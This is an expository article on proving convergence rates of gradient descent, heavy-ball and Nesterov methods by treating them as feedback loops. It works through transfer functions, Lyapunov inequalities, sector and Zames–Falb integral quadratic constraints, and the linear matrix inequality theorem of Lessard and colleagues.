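# Optimisation algorithms as feedback systems: convergence proofs by frequency-domain methods and integral quadratic constraints

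## How is an optimisation algorithm a feedback system?

An optimisation algorithm searches for the point where a function f is smallest. First-order methods do this using only gradients. At each step they compute ∇f, the vector of slopes of f at some point, and move in the opposite direction. Gradient descent is the oldest and simplest first-order method. The heavy-ball method, which Boris Polyak published in 1964, and Yurii Nesterov's later accelerated method add momentum, so that each step also continues part of the previous one. With suitable parameters, all three eventually reach the minimum of a well-behaved function. The practical question is how many steps they need and whether that number can be guaranteed in advance.

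Control theory studies feedback loops, in which a system is corrected using measurements of its output, as in a thermostat or an autopilot. An iterative optimisation algorithm is also a feedback loop, because it evaluates the gradient at the current point and uses the result to compute the next one. *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Lessard, Recht and Packard, 2014) uses this similarity to prove convergence, with tools that control engineers developed for loops containing a component they know only roughly, which here is the gradient.

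### The functions and the rate

The theory fixes two numbers, 0 < m < L, and considers every differentiable function whose gradient has slope between m and L in every direction. Such a function f belongs to the class S(m, L), which means that

m‖x − y‖² ≤ (∇f(x) − ∇f(y))ᵀ(x − y) ≤ L‖x − y‖² for all points x and y.

The left inequality is strong convexity, which means that f curves upwards everywhere at least as much as a parabola with second derivative m, so it has exactly one minimiser, x⋆. The right inequality is smoothness, which limits how fast the gradient can change. In one variable, the simplest members are the parabolas f(x) = ½λx² with λ between m and L. The function f(x) = ½x² + 24 log cosh x is a member that is not a parabola. The slope of its derivative, x + 24 tanh x, falls from 25 at the origin towards 1 far away, so f belongs to S(1, 25).

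The condition ratio is κ = L/m, and a large κ means a hard problem. In two dimensions, a function with a large κ can have a long, narrow valley, where steps short enough to avoid overshooting on the steep walls make little progress along the floor.

A method converges linearly with rate ρ, for some ρ below 1, if there is a constant K such that

‖xₖ − x⋆‖ ≤ K ρᵏ ‖x₀ − x⋆‖ for every step k.

Errors of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on have rate 0.9 with K = 1, and they gain a decimal digit of accuracy about every 22 steps. The constant K is needed because momentum methods do not get closer to the minimum at every step. The worst-case rate over a class is the smallest ρ that works for every function in the class and every starting point (strictly, the infimum of the values that work). Lessard (2022) warns in *The Analysis of Optimization Algorithms* that K can grow without bound as ρ approaches this smallest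 value. A rate therefore describes long-run behaviour, and two algorithms with the same rate may differ considerably over the first fifty steps.

### Linear systems

A linear time-invariant system is a recursion with fixed matrices that turns an input sequence u into an output sequence y:

ξₖ₊₁ = Aξₖ + Buₖ, yₖ = Cξₖ.

The vector ξ is the state, the system's memory. A scalar example is a leaky tank that loses half its contents every hour and receives an inflow u, so ξₖ₊₁ = 0.5ξₖ + uₖ and yₖ = ξₖ. Pouring one litre into the empty tank gives the outputs 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on from the next hour onwards.

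If the input is a geometric sequence, uₖ = zᵏ for a complex number z, the system has a response of the same form, G(z)zᵏ. The factor G(z) is called the transfer function. For the tank, substitution gives zG = 0.5G + 1, so G(z) = 1/(z − 0.5). The tank multiplies a constant inflow (z = 1) by 2 and an inflow that alternates in sign (z = −1) by −2/3, so it damps fast oscillation. The general formula is G(z) = C(zI − A)⁻¹B.

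The poles of G are the values of z at which G is infinite, and they are the eigenvalues of A unless factors cancel. The spectral radius of A is the largest magnitude of its eigenvalues. For the tank, A is a single number, so the spectral radius is its absolute value, 0.5. With no input, the state after k steps is Aᵏξ₀, and the k-th root of ‖Aᵏ‖ tends to the spectral radius as k grows. Control engineers call the system stable when the state tends to zero from every initial value, which happens exactly when the spectral radius is below 1.

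*Tannenbaum's gain-margin optimization meets Polyak's heavy-ball algorithm* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this yes-or-no test into a test for a convergence rate by replacing z with ρz and checking whether the rescaled system is still stable. The tank becomes 1/(ρz − 0.5), whose pole at 0.5/ρ lies inside the unit circle for every ρ above 0.5.

### Three algorithms in one form

Setting uₖ = ∇f(yₖ) closes the loop, because the gradient is evaluated at the linear system's output and returned as its input. The matrices A, B and C then describe the algorithm, and the problem enters only through ∇f. The three methods below are in the forms that Lessard and colleagues use, with constant step size α and momentum β. Semicolons separate the rows of a matrix, and in d dimensions each entry multiplies the d × d identity.

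| Method | State | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | xₖ | 1 | −α | 1 |
| Heavy-ball | (xₖ; xₖ₋₁) | (1+β, −β; 1, 0) | (−α; 0) | (1, 0) |
| Nesterov | (xₖ; xₖ₋₁) | (1+β, −β; 1, 0) | (−α; 0) | (1+β, −β) |

Eliminating u and y recovers the familiar updates. For gradient descent the recursion reads xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − αuₖ with yₖ = xₖ, which is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α∇f(xₖ).

In the heavy-ball method the second row of A only copies the current point into the slot for the previous one. The first row gives xₖ₊₁ = (1+β)xₖ − βxₖ₋₁ − αuₖ, and since yₖ = xₖ this is

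xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α∇f(xₖ) + β(xₖ − xₖ₋₁).

For Nesterov's method the output is yₖ = xₖ + β(xₖ − xₖ₋₁), a point slightly ahead of the current one. The first row of A is the same combination, so the update becomes

xₖ₊₁ = yₖ − α∇f(yₖ).

The two momentum methods thus share A and B. They differ only in C, that is, in where they evaluate the gradient.

The transfer functions from gradient to output are −α/(z − 1) for gradient descent, −αz/((z − 1)(z − β)) for heavy-ball and −α((1+β)z − β)/((z − 1)(z − β)) for Nesterov. Wu and colleagues attach the minus sign to the gradient, so they write α/(z − 1) for gradient descent. All three functions tend to zero as z grows. Wu and colleagues attribute this to causality, since an algorithm that computes each point by an explicit formula cannot use the gradient at xₖ₊₁ to find xₖ₊₁.

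For some algorithms, fixed matrices cannot describe the known half of the loop. Lessard lists gradient descent with a shrinking step size, whose matrices change on a schedule, and the nonlinear conjugate gradient method, whose parameters depend on the values it has computed so far. Some other methods update their state nonlinearly. One can still draw each of these as a feedback loop, but the tests on poles and eigenvalues no longer apply.

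### Why A has an eigenvalue of 1

When the loop is at rest at the minimiser, the gradient is zero, so the input is zero and the state equation reduces to ξ⋆ = Aξ⋆. A must therefore have an eigenvalue of 1, with ξ⋆ as its eigenvector. Since the minimiser could lie anywhere, this has to hold in each of the d directions. All three methods satisfy this condition, since gradient descent has A = 1 and the A matrices of the momentum methods have eigenvalues 1 and β.

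An algorithm without this eigenvalue can converge to a point that is not the minimum. For example, the iteration xₖ₊₁ = 0.99xₖ − α∇f(xₖ) with α = 0.1 and f(x) = ½(x − 10)² comes to rest where 0.11x = 1, at about 9.09, although the minimum is at 10. The factor 0.99 pulls the iterate towards zero, and a nonzero gradient has to balance that pull.

Control engineers know this condition as the internal model principle. In Wu and colleagues' version, the output has to track an unknown constant signal x⋆, and a linear system can do so without error only if it contains an accumulator, which is a pole at z = 1. Every convergent algorithm of this kind therefore has a transfer function with the factor 1/(z − 1), and the designer can choose only the rest. *Structure, Analysis, and Synthesis of First-Order Algorithms* (Miller, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) extends the factorisation to sums of several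 functions and to algorithms that run over networks with delays. In that setting, the internal model depends only on the network, and the tunable parameters are in a separate core.

### Quadratic functions: the loop becomes linear

If f is quadratic, f(y) = ½yᵀQy − pᵀy + r, its gradient is Q(y − x⋆), where the eigenvalues of Q lie between m and L. Substituting this into the loop leaves a linear recursion:

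ξₖ₊₁ − ξ⋆ = T(ξₖ − ξ⋆), with T = A + BQC.

The recursion splits into a scalar problem along each eigenvector of Q, each with one slope λ. The worst-case rate is then the largest spectral radius of T over λ from m to L.

For gradient descent, T is the number 1 − αλ. Its magnitude stays below 1 for every λ up to L exactly when 0 < α < 2/L. The rate is the larger of |1 − αm| and |1 − αL|. The best step size, α = 2/(L+m), makes these two equal and gives a rate of (κ−1)/(κ+1).

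For heavy-ball T = (1+β−αλ, −β; 1, 0), and its eigenvalues are the roots of

p(z) = z² − (1+β−αλ)z + β.

For β between 0 and 1 and small positive αλ, the roots lie near 1 and β, inside the unit circle. Their product is always β, so a complex pair has magnitude √β and remains inside. Real roots can leave the unit circle only through 1 or −1. No root reaches 1, because p(1) = αλ is never zero. A root reaches −1 exactly when p(−1) = 2(1+β) − αλ is zero, so the limit on the step size is 2(1+β)/L. With β = 0.9 this is 3.8/L, nearly double the limit of 2/L without momentum.

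For Nesterov's method, the same calculation gives a step-size limit of 2(1+β)/((1+2β)L). At β = 0.9 this is about 1.36/L, which is lower than the limit for gradient descent. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) uses both limits in reverse, to give the largest curvature at which a given step size is stable.

The best heavy-ball tuning also follows from p. Its roots are complex when αλ lies between (1−√β)² and (1+√β)², and the rate is √β throughout that range. Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2023), in *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method*, call the parameter choices that keep αλ in this range for every slope λ the robust region. The smallest β in this region satisfies αm = (1−√β)² and αL = (1+√β)². Taking square roots and adding gives √α(√L + √m) = 2, so α = 4/(√L + √m)². Dividing the square roots instead gives the rate, √β =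 (√κ−1)/(√κ+1).

Lessard and colleagues tabulate the rates for standard and optimal tunings. Each rate is exact, meaning that some quadratic attains it. The last two columns give the results for κ = 100.

| Method and tuning | Parameters | Worst-case rate on quadratics | Rate at κ = 100 | Steps per decimal digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, standard | α = 1/L | 1 − 1/κ | 0.990 | 229 |
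| Gradient descent, optimal | α = 2/(L+m) | (κ−1)/(κ+1) | 0.980 | 115 |
| Nesterov, standard | α = 1/L, β = (√κ−1)/(√κ+1) | 1 − 1/√κ | 0.900 | 22 |
| Nesterov, optimal | α = 4/(3L+m), β = (√(3κ+1)−2)/(√(3κ+1)+2) | 1 − 2/√(3κ+1) | 0.885 | 19 |
| Heavy-ball, optimal | α = 4/(√L+√m)², β = ((√κ−1)/(√κ+1))² | (√κ−1)/(√κ+1) | 0.818 | 11 |

Momentum replaces κ with its square root in the convergence rate. Heavy-ball at κ = 10,000 converges at exactly the same rate as well-tuned gradient descent at κ = 100. Gradient descent at κ = 10,000 needs about 11,500 steps for each additional decimal digit of accuracy.

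The optimal tunings leave little room for error, though. For both gradient descent and heavy-ball, the optimal step is κ/(κ+1) times the stability limit. At κ = 100, underestimating L by a little over 1% can make the method diverge.

### Lyapunov's inequality

There is a second way to certify a linear loop, and it does not mention eigenvalues. The spectral radius of T is below ρ if and only if some positive definite matrix P satisfies

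TᵀPT − ρ²P ≺ 0,

where ≺ 0 means that the matrix on the left has only negative eigenvalues. Aleksandr Lyapunov's idea was to measure the error by an energy, V(ξ) = (ξ − ξ⋆)ᵀP(ξ − ξ⋆). The inequality states that one step multiplies V by less than ρ², wherever the state is. Chaining k steps gives

‖ξₖ − ξ⋆‖ ≤ √cond(P) ρᵏ ‖ξ₀ − ξ⋆‖,

with cond(P) the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P. So the constant K comes along with the proof. For a scalar loop the inequality is just T² < ρ², and any positive number serves as P.

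With two state variables, the choice of P matters because the Euclidean length of the state vector can grow temporarily even in a stable loop. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Acceleration of Heavy Ball beyond Quadratics*, give the example β = 0.9 and αλ = 0.1. The spectral radius of T is 0.9487, yet a single step can lengthen the state vector by a factor of 2.21. *Transient growth of accelerated optimization algorithms* (2021) finds that heavy-ball and Nesterov can both initially move away from the minimum on quadratics.

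With its optimal tuning for κ = 100, heavy-ball can move away from the minimiser before converging on the parabola whose gradient has slope m. If the previous point is the minimiser and the current one is at distance 1, the iterate is already moving outwards, and its distance after k steps is (k+1)(9/11)ᵏ. This peaks at 2.24 after four steps and first falls below 1 at step 14. If the previous and current points are the same, the distance does not grow.

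The unknown P enters Lyapunov's inequality linearly, so a computer can search for it reliably. For quadratics, this search is a roundabout way to find an eigenvalue. It is useful because an argument about decreasing energy can still hold when T changes from one step to the next.

### When the slope changes from step to step

When f is not quadratic, the matrix T can change from step to step. For a twice-differentiable f, Wang and colleagues write ∇f(xₖ) = Hₖ(xₖ − x⋆), where Hₖ is the average of the second-derivative matrix along the straight line from xₖ to the minimiser x⋆. In one variable, Hₖ is a number λₖ between m and L. For the function with derivative x + 24 tanh x, λₖ is 1.24 at xₖ = 100, 3.4 at xₖ = 10 and nearly 25 close to the minimiser. The recursion keeps its form, but T now depends on λₖ, so the error after k steps involves the product of k different matrices.

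Gradient descent still converges when Hₖ changes from step to step, because its matrices I − αHₖ are symmetric. The spectral radius of a symmetric matrix equals the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so each step shrinks the error at least as fast as the rate for quadratics, and so does any sequence of steps. This argument does not apply to the heavy-ball method, whose matrices are not symmetric.

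For m = 1 and L = 25, the optimal tuning is α = 1/9 and β = 4/9. The matrix for slope 1 is (4/3, −4/9; 1, 0), and for slope 25 it is (−4/3, −4/9; 1, 0). Each has spectral radius 2/3, so each is stable on its own. Their product is (−20/9, 16/27; 4/3, −4/9), which has spectral radius 2.59, so if the slope alternated between 1 and 25, the error would grow by a factor of about 1.6 per step.

No function in S(1, 25) can produce that alternation. The growing trajectory passes through x = 1, where the gradient would have to be 1, and then through x ≈ 1.61, where it would have to be about 40. Between those points the gradient would have to rise with a slope of about 64, far above the limit of 25. Checking each constant slope separately is therefore too optimistic, and allowing the slope to jump freely is too pessimistic, because the gradients at all the iterates come from the same function.

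The product is hard to control directly. Wang and colleagues tried to control it by bounding how much the eigenvectors turn between consecutive steps, but in August 2023 they had to add a condition to their acceleration theorem. This condition holds naturally when the second-derivative matrix is diagonal.

Rudolf Kalman's 1957 conjecture that checking every constant slope is enough to establish stability is false. For discrete-time loops, according to *Duality bounds for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (2020), it is trivially true with one state variable but already has counterexamples with two. Gradient descent has one state variable per dimension and the momentum methods have two. The conjecture fails for heavy-ball, which with Polyak's tuning converges on all of S(m, L) only for κ below 9 + 4√5 (about 17.9), as Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč confirm in *Two Answers on Heavy-Ball Dynamics*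 (2026).

Control theorists call a feedback loop between a known linear system and a nonlinearity known only by its bounds a Lur'e system, and *Optimal Design of Distributed Inexact Gradient Tracking* (2026) describes first-order algorithms this way. Such a loop is absolutely stable if it settles for every nonlinearity within the bounds. In *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture*, Seiler and Carrasco (2020) pose the problem as finding the largest k for which the loop is stable whenever the slope stays between 0 and k. For an optimisation algorithm, we also want the convergence rate, which is the smallest ρ that holds for every f in S(m, L), given A, B, C, m and L. There are infinitely many such functions, so a proof can use only properties that all their gradients share.

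## What can be known about a gradient without knowing the function?

Control theorists replace an unknown component in a loop with any sequence of outputs u that, together with the inputs y, satisfies certain inequalities the real component always obeys. Lessard and colleagues apply this to the gradient. The gradient of every function in S(m, L) produces sequences that satisfy the inequalities, so any result proved for all such sequences also holds for the real algorithm.

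The inequalities may also admit sequences that no function in the class can produce. *Synthesis of the Transient Behaviour of Optimization Algorithms* (2026) calls the replacement a relaxation because the worst case over this larger set is at least as bad as the true one. A rate proved this way is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case rate, and how tight the bound is depends on which inequalities the proof uses.

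The inequalities are quadratic in y and u, and Lyapunov's energy is also quadratic, so a computer can handle the two together. Control theorists call these inequalities integral quadratic constraints (IQCs) because in continuous time they integrate over the signals. For an algorithm, a sum over the steps replaces the integral. The method also applies beyond gradients. *Exponential Stability Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Boczar, Lessard and colleagues, 2017) lists constraints for unknown time delays and for friction that makes a mechanism stick.

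From here on, y denotes the position relative to the minimiser, so the minimiser is at the origin and the gradient there is zero. Using the constraints does not require knowing where the minimiser is, since, as Lessard points out, the proofs assume only that it exists.

### The sector constraint

Every f in S(m, L) contains at least a parabola of curvature m. Subtracting it leaves

g(y) = f(y) − f(0) − (m/2)‖y‖²,

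a convex function whose smallest value is 0, at the origin. Its gradient is v = u − my, with slope between 0 and L − m. Any such function satisfies, for all points x and y,

g(x) ≥ g(y) + ∇g(y)ᵀ(x − y) + ‖∇g(x) − ∇g(y)‖² / (2(L − m)).

The first two terms on the right describe the tangent plane at y, and a convex function never falls below its tangent planes. The third term is a lower bound on the height of g above this plane at x. Subtracting the tangent plane from g leaves a remainder whose minimum is zero, at y. A gradient step of size 1/(L − m) from x lowers the remainder by at least the third term, and since the remainder cannot go below zero, it must have been at least that large at x.

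This property is called co-coercivity. Writing it a second time with x and y exchanged and adding the two versions cancels the function values:

(∇g(x) − ∇g(y))ᵀ(x − y) ≥ ‖∇g(x) − ∇g(y)‖² / (L − m).

Now let x be the minimiser, where ∇g is zero. This leaves (L − m)vᵀy ≥ ‖v‖², and substituting v = u − my gives the sector constraint:

(u − my)ᵀ(Ly − u) ≥ 0.

If m = 1, L = 10 and y = 1, a gradient of 5 satisfies the constraint because (5 − 1)(10 − 5) = 20 is positive, while a gradient of 12 violates it because (12 − 1)(10 − 12) = −22 is negative. In one variable, the constraint means that u/y lies between m and L, so the graph of the gradient stays in the wedge, or sector, between the lines through the origin with slopes m and L. In more dimensions, u must lie in the ball that has my and Ly at opposite ends of a diameter. For m = 1 and L = 10, this allows the gradient to point up to 55° away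 from the line through y and the minimiser.

The ball is enough to prove convergence. Gradient descent with α = 2/(L + m) moves from y to y − αu. Since u lies in its ball, αu lies in a ball centred at y with radius (κ−1)/(κ+1) times ‖y‖, so the new point is at most that far from the minimiser. This is the same rate as for twice-differentiable functions, but the proof does not use second derivatives.

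The argument treats each step separately, so the function could change at every step, even at the choice of an adversary, as long as each new function belongs to S(m, L) and has the same minimiser. The function need not be convex. For example, f(y) = 2.75y² + 4 sin y − 4y cos y has derivative y(5.5 + 4 sin y), so u/y stays between 1.5 and 9.5 and the sector constraint for m = 1 and L = 10 holds everywhere. The function is not convex, because its second derivative at y = π is about −7, but gradient descent with α = 2/11 still converges on it at rate 9/11 or better.

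This generality is a problem for momentum methods. The growing heavy-ball trajectory in the previous section, with slopes alternating between 1 and 25, satisfies the sector constraint for m = 1 and L = 25 at every step. A convergence proof that used only the sector constraint would also apply to that trajectory, so no such proof can exist for this tuning. Ruling out the trajectory requires an inequality that relates gradients at different points.

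### The off-by-one constraint

George Zames and Peter Falb found a family of such inequalities in the 1960s, for feedback loops in continuous time. Turner (2021), in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, gives a short derivation. Let φ be the derivative of a convex function F of one variable, and let x(t) be a signal that dies away. Because F lies above its tangents,

(x(t) − x(t−τ)) φ(x(t)) ≥ F(x(t)) − F(x(t−τ)) for any delay τ.

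Integrating over all time makes the right side vanish, since delaying a signal does not change the total area under F(x(t)). What remains is

∫ x(t) φ(x(t)) dt ≥ ∫ x(t−τ) φ(x(t)) dt.

So φ(x) correlates at least as strongly with x as with any delayed copy of x. The terms cancel only because F is the same function at both times.

An optimisation algorithm has a first step, and a proof about it should hold after any finite number of steps, so Lessard and colleagues use a sum that telescopes. They also use the bounds m and L, through the quantity

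qₜ = (L − m) g(yₜ) − ½‖vₜ‖², with vₜ = uₜ − myₜ.

Co-coercivity between yₜ and the minimiser shows that qₜ is never negative. Now apply co-coercivity to two successive points, with yₜ₋₁ as x and yₜ as y, and multiply by L − m:

(L − m) vₜᵀ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁) ≥ (L − m)(g(yₜ) − g(yₜ₋₁)) + ½‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖².

Subtract vₜᵀ(vₜ − vₜ₋₁) from both sides. On the right, the products of vₜ and vₜ₋₁ cancel, leaving exactly qₜ − qₜ₋₁. On the left, the terms combine into

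pₜ = (uₜ − myₜ)ᵀ(L(yₜ − yₜ₋₁) − (uₜ − uₜ₋₁)).

Hence pₜ ≥ qₜ − qₜ₋₁. The first step has no predecessor, so there the minimiser takes the place of the previous point. The left side becomes the sector expression, sₜ = (uₜ − myₜ)ᵀ(Lyₜ − uₜ), and the same algebra gives s₀ ≥ q₀. Adding everything up, each q cancels against the next one until only the last remains:

s₀ + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≥ qₖ ≥ 0 for every k.

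This is the off-by-one constraint. It bounds the running total, although individual terms can be negative. With m = 1, L = 10 and the gradient 5y, moving from y₀ = 1 to y₁ = 0.5 gives s₀ = 20 and p₁ = −5. The total is 15, which is above q₁ = 2.5.

The constraint excludes the growing heavy-ball trajectory because the trajectory's total is negative. At x = 1 the gradient is 1, so s₀ = 0. At x ≈ 1.61 the gradient is about 40.2, so p₁ is about 38.6 × (−24), and the total is −927.

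In two or more dimensions, the off-by-one constraint also uses the fact that u is a gradient. For example, the map that multiplies y by 5.5 and adds 4.5 times y rotated anticlockwise by a right angle satisfies the sector constraint for m = 1 and L = 10, and the same inequality holds for the differences between any two points. But the map is not the gradient of any function, because the function would have to decrease all the way round a clockwise circle centred on the origin and still return to its starting value. Moving from (0, 1) to (1, 0) gives s₀ = 0 and p₁ = −40.5, which violates the off-by-one constraint.

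This distinction matters for acceleration. Lessard computed rates for Nesterov's method with its standard tuning, assuming only that the slope condition holds between every pair of points, as it does for the rotated map. The rates were no better than those from the sector constraint alone, and they guaranteed convergence only for fairly small κ. Adding inequalities that contain function values, which exist only when the map is a true gradient, gave a better rate than Nesterov's proof.

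### Four kinds of constraint

The sector constraint holds at each step separately, while the off-by-one constraint holds for running totals. Lessard and colleagues distinguish four kinds of IQC in this way. Let σₜ be the quadratic expression at step t.

| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | σₜ ≥ 0 at every step | Sector constraint |
| ρ-hard | σ₀ + ρ⁻²σ₁ + … + ρ⁻²ᵏσₖ ≥ 0 for every k | Weighted off-by-one constraint, below |
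| Hard | σ₀ + σ₁ + … + σₖ ≥ 0 for every k | Off-by-one constraint |
| Soft | The sum over all steps is at least 0, for inputs whose squares have a finite sum | Comparison with the next step |

Each kind of IQC in the table implies the ones below it. Terminology varies between authors. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) uses "time domain" for the IQCs labelled hard in the table.

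Comparing each point with the next one instead of the previous one gives a constraint that is soft but not hard. For a convex g with minimum 0 at the origin, the sum of ∇g(yₜ)ᵀ(yₜ − yₜ₊₁) from step 0 to step k is at least g(y₀) − g(yₖ₊₁). If the signal dies away, g(yₖ₊₁) tends to zero, so the total over all steps is nonnegative. Partial sums can still be negative. With g(y) = ½y² and the sequence 1, 2, 0, 0, …, the terms are −1, 4, 0, 0, …, so the sum is negative after the first term. A soft constraint is awkward for proving convergence directly, because it applies only to signals that already die away.

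ρ-hard constraints are used to prove convergence rates. A proof of rate ρ must show that the energy at step k, divided by ρ²ᵏ, stays bounded, so it multiplies the energy inequality for step t by ρ⁻²ᵗ before summing over the steps. The constraint must also hold under this weighting. If the constraint is only hard, the argument works only at ρ = 1, where it shows that the iterates stay bounded but not that they converge.

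*On the exponential convergence of input-output signals of nonlinear feedback systems* (Khong, Su and Zhao, 2022) shows that for certain Lur'e systems the ordinary IQC stability test already implies convergence at some rate below 1, but it is difficult to obtain a useful value for that rate. Boczar and colleagues show that if the squared response of the state, summed over time, is at most c times the summed squares of any disturbance, the rate is at most √(1 − 1/c). This bound can be loose. For example, a leaky tank that keeps 90% of its contents each hour has rate 0.9. It amplifies a constant inflow tenfold, so c = 100 and the formula gives 0.995. At that rate, each decimal digit of accuracy takes 458 steps, compared with 22 at the true rate.

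### Weighting the off-by-one constraint

The plain off-by-one constraint can fail when its terms are weighted. If y starts at 1 and halves at every step, the gradient 5y, again with m = 1 and L = 10, gives s₀ = 20 and pₜ = −20yₜ² for each later term. The unweighted total stays positive. With ρ = 0.5, however, the weights grow by a factor of four per step, which cancels the decay of yₜ², so the weighted terms are 20, −20, −20 and so on. Their total is negative from the third term onwards.

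Lessard and colleagues repair this by mixing in some of the sector constraint. From the second step on, they replace pₜ by (1 − ρ²)sₜ + ρ²pₜ. Since sₜ ≥ qₜ and pₜ ≥ qₜ − qₜ₋₁, the mixture satisfies

(1 − ρ²)sₜ + ρ²pₜ ≥ qₜ − ρ²qₜ₋₁.

Multiplied by ρ⁻²ᵗ, the right side becomes ρ⁻²ᵗqₜ − ρ⁻²⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾qₜ₋₁, which telescopes again. The weighted total is at least ρ⁻²ᵏqₖ, which is never negative. Written out, the mixture is

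(uₜ − myₜ)ᵀ(L(yₜ − ρ²yₜ₋₁) − (uₜ − ρ²uₜ₋₁)),

so the weighted constraint differs from the plain one only in multiplying the previous point and gradient by ρ². In the halving example, the weighted terms are now 20, 10, 10 and so on.

A proof can use a smaller share of pₜ than this, but not a larger one. If sₜ has weight λ₁ and pₜ has weight λ₂, both nonnegative, the condition is λ₂ ≤ ρ²(λ₁ + λ₂). The faster the rate to be proved, the less the proof can use the fact that the function stays the same. The comparison with the previous step can have at most 81% of the weight for a rate of 0.9, and at most 25% for a rate of 0.5.

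### The Zames–Falb family

Comparing each point with the one j steps back, instead of the previous one, gives an off-by-j constraint, and the proof hardly changes. The first j terms have no earlier point to compare with, and each is at least qₜ. Every later term is at least qₜ − qₜ₋ⱼ. Summing these bounds cancels all but at most the last j q's, none of which is negative.

Since each of these inequalities is valid, so is any weighted average of them. Choose weights h₁, h₂, … that are nonnegative and add up to at most 1, and give whatever is left over to the sector constraint. The result is the time-domain Zames–Falb inequality. For every k, the sum over t from 0 to k of

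(uₜ − myₜ)ᵀ[(Lyₜ − uₜ) − h₁(Lyₜ₋₁ − uₜ₋₁) − h₂(Lyₜ₋₂ − uₜ₋₂) − …]

is at least 0, where terms from before step 0 count as zero. Setting all the h's to zero recovers the sector constraint, and h₁ = 1 recovers the off-by-one constraint. In the frequency domain, the h's become the coefficients of a filter, which control engineers call a multiplier.

For the ρ-hard version, Boczar and colleagues require

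ρ⁻²h₁ + ρ⁻⁴h₂ + ρ⁻⁶h₃ + … ≤ 1.

At ρ = 0.9, this limits h₁ to 0.81, h₁₀ to 0.12 and h₂₀ to 0.015, so comparisons with the distant past contribute very little. Miller and colleagues state the condition with ρ⁻ʲ where Boczar and colleagues have ρ⁻²ʲ, but only the notation differs, because they apply the filter to signals already multiplied by ρ⁻ᵗ. When the objective is a sum of several functions, they give each function its own set of coefficients.

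If f is symmetric about its minimiser, the h's may also be negative, provided the condition uses their absolute values. The tangent argument then works with −yₜ₋ⱼ as well as yₜ₋ⱼ, since g has the same value at both. Boczar and colleagues tested how much the larger family helps on two control loops containing an arctangent, which has this symmetry. In the first loop, the sector and off-by-one constraints together gave the true rate. In the second, six constraints still left a gap, which almost closed once negative coefficients were allowed. Negative coefficients cannot be used for a guarantee over all of S(m, L), because most functions in the class are not symmetric.

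### Encoding a constraint as a filter and a matrix

Constraints must share a format for a computer to use them, so Lessard and colleagues write each one as a pair (Ψ, M). Ψ is a stable linear system that takes y and u as inputs and outputs a vector z, and M is a fixed symmetric matrix. The quadratic expression at step t is σₜ = zₜᵀMzₜ.

The filter for the sector constraint has no memory. It outputs zₜ = (Lyₜ − uₜ; uₜ − myₜ), and M = (0, 1; 1, 0) multiplies the two entries together, giving σₜ = 2(uₜ − myₜ)ᵀ(Lyₜ − uₜ). The factor of 2 does not affect the sign.

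The weighted off-by-one constraint has to store one value from the previous step, which the filter keeps in a state ζ:

ζₜ₊₁ = −Lyₜ + uₜ, zₜ = (ρ²ζₜ + Lyₜ − uₜ; uₜ − myₜ), ζ₀ = 0.

M is the same as before. Replacing ρ² by 1 in the output gives the plain off-by-one constraint. In the earlier example with gradient 5y, the plain filter stores ζ₁ = −10 + 5 = −5 after the first step. At y₁ = 0.5 it outputs z₁ = (−2.5; 2), whose entries multiply to −5, the value of p₁ found above. The filter for a Zames–Falb constraint that goes back s steps stores s such values and multiplies them by h₁ to hₛ in its output.

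The filter's inputs are the same y and u that pass between the algorithm and the gradient, so one can merge its state with the algorithm's. The heavy-ball and Nesterov methods each have two state variables per dimension, and the off-by-one filter adds a third. In the merged system, z is a linear function of those three variables and u. The equations no longer contain the gradient, and u is an input constrained only by the IQC on z.

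## How does a matrix inequality prove a convergence rate?

Let w be the state of the merged system, which consists of the algorithm's state ξ and the filter's state ζ. Its equations have fixed matrices:

wₖ₊₁ = Âwₖ + B̂uₖ, zₖ = Ĉwₖ + D̂uₖ.

For quadratic functions, Lyapunov's inequality proves a rate by exhibiting an energy that shrinks at every step. The main theorem of Lessard and colleagues extends this to a loop whose input u is unknown apart from a constraint. Suppose the gradient satisfies the ρ-hard constraint encoded by the pair (Ψ, M), and suppose some positive definite matrix P and some number λ ≥ 0 satisfy

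(ÂᵀPÂ − ρ²P, ÂᵀPB̂; B̂ᵀPÂ, B̂ᵀPB̂) + λ(Ĉ, D̂)ᵀM(Ĉ, D̂) ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. Then, from every starting state and for every k,

‖ξₖ‖ ≤ √cond(P) ρᵏ ‖ξ₀‖.

The minimiser is still at the origin, so these norms measure the error. For a fixed ρ, the left side of the condition is linear in the unknowns P and λ, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI).

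### The proof, line by line

Multiplying a matrix without positive eigenvalues by the same vector on both sides gives a number that is at most zero. Take the vector (wₜ; uₜ). Since Âwₜ + B̂uₜ is the next state and Ĉwₜ + D̂uₜ is the filter's output, the LMI becomes

Vₜ₊₁ − ρ²Vₜ + λσₜ ≤ 0, with Vₜ = wₜᵀPwₜ and σₜ = zₜᵀMzₜ.

Multiply this by ρ⁻²ᵗ:

ρ⁻²ᵗVₜ₊₁ − ρ⁻²⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾Vₜ + λρ⁻²ᵗσₜ ≤ 0.

Now add the inequalities for t = 0 to k − 1. The energy terms telescope, leaving only the last and the first:

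ρ⁻²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾Vₖ − ρ²V₀ + λ(σ₀ + ρ⁻²σ₁ + … + ρ⁻²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾σₖ₋₁) ≤ 0.

The bracketed term is nonnegative by the definition of a ρ-hard constraint. Dropping it cannot increase the left side, so the inequality still holds, and rearranging gives Vₖ ≤ ρ²ᵏV₀.

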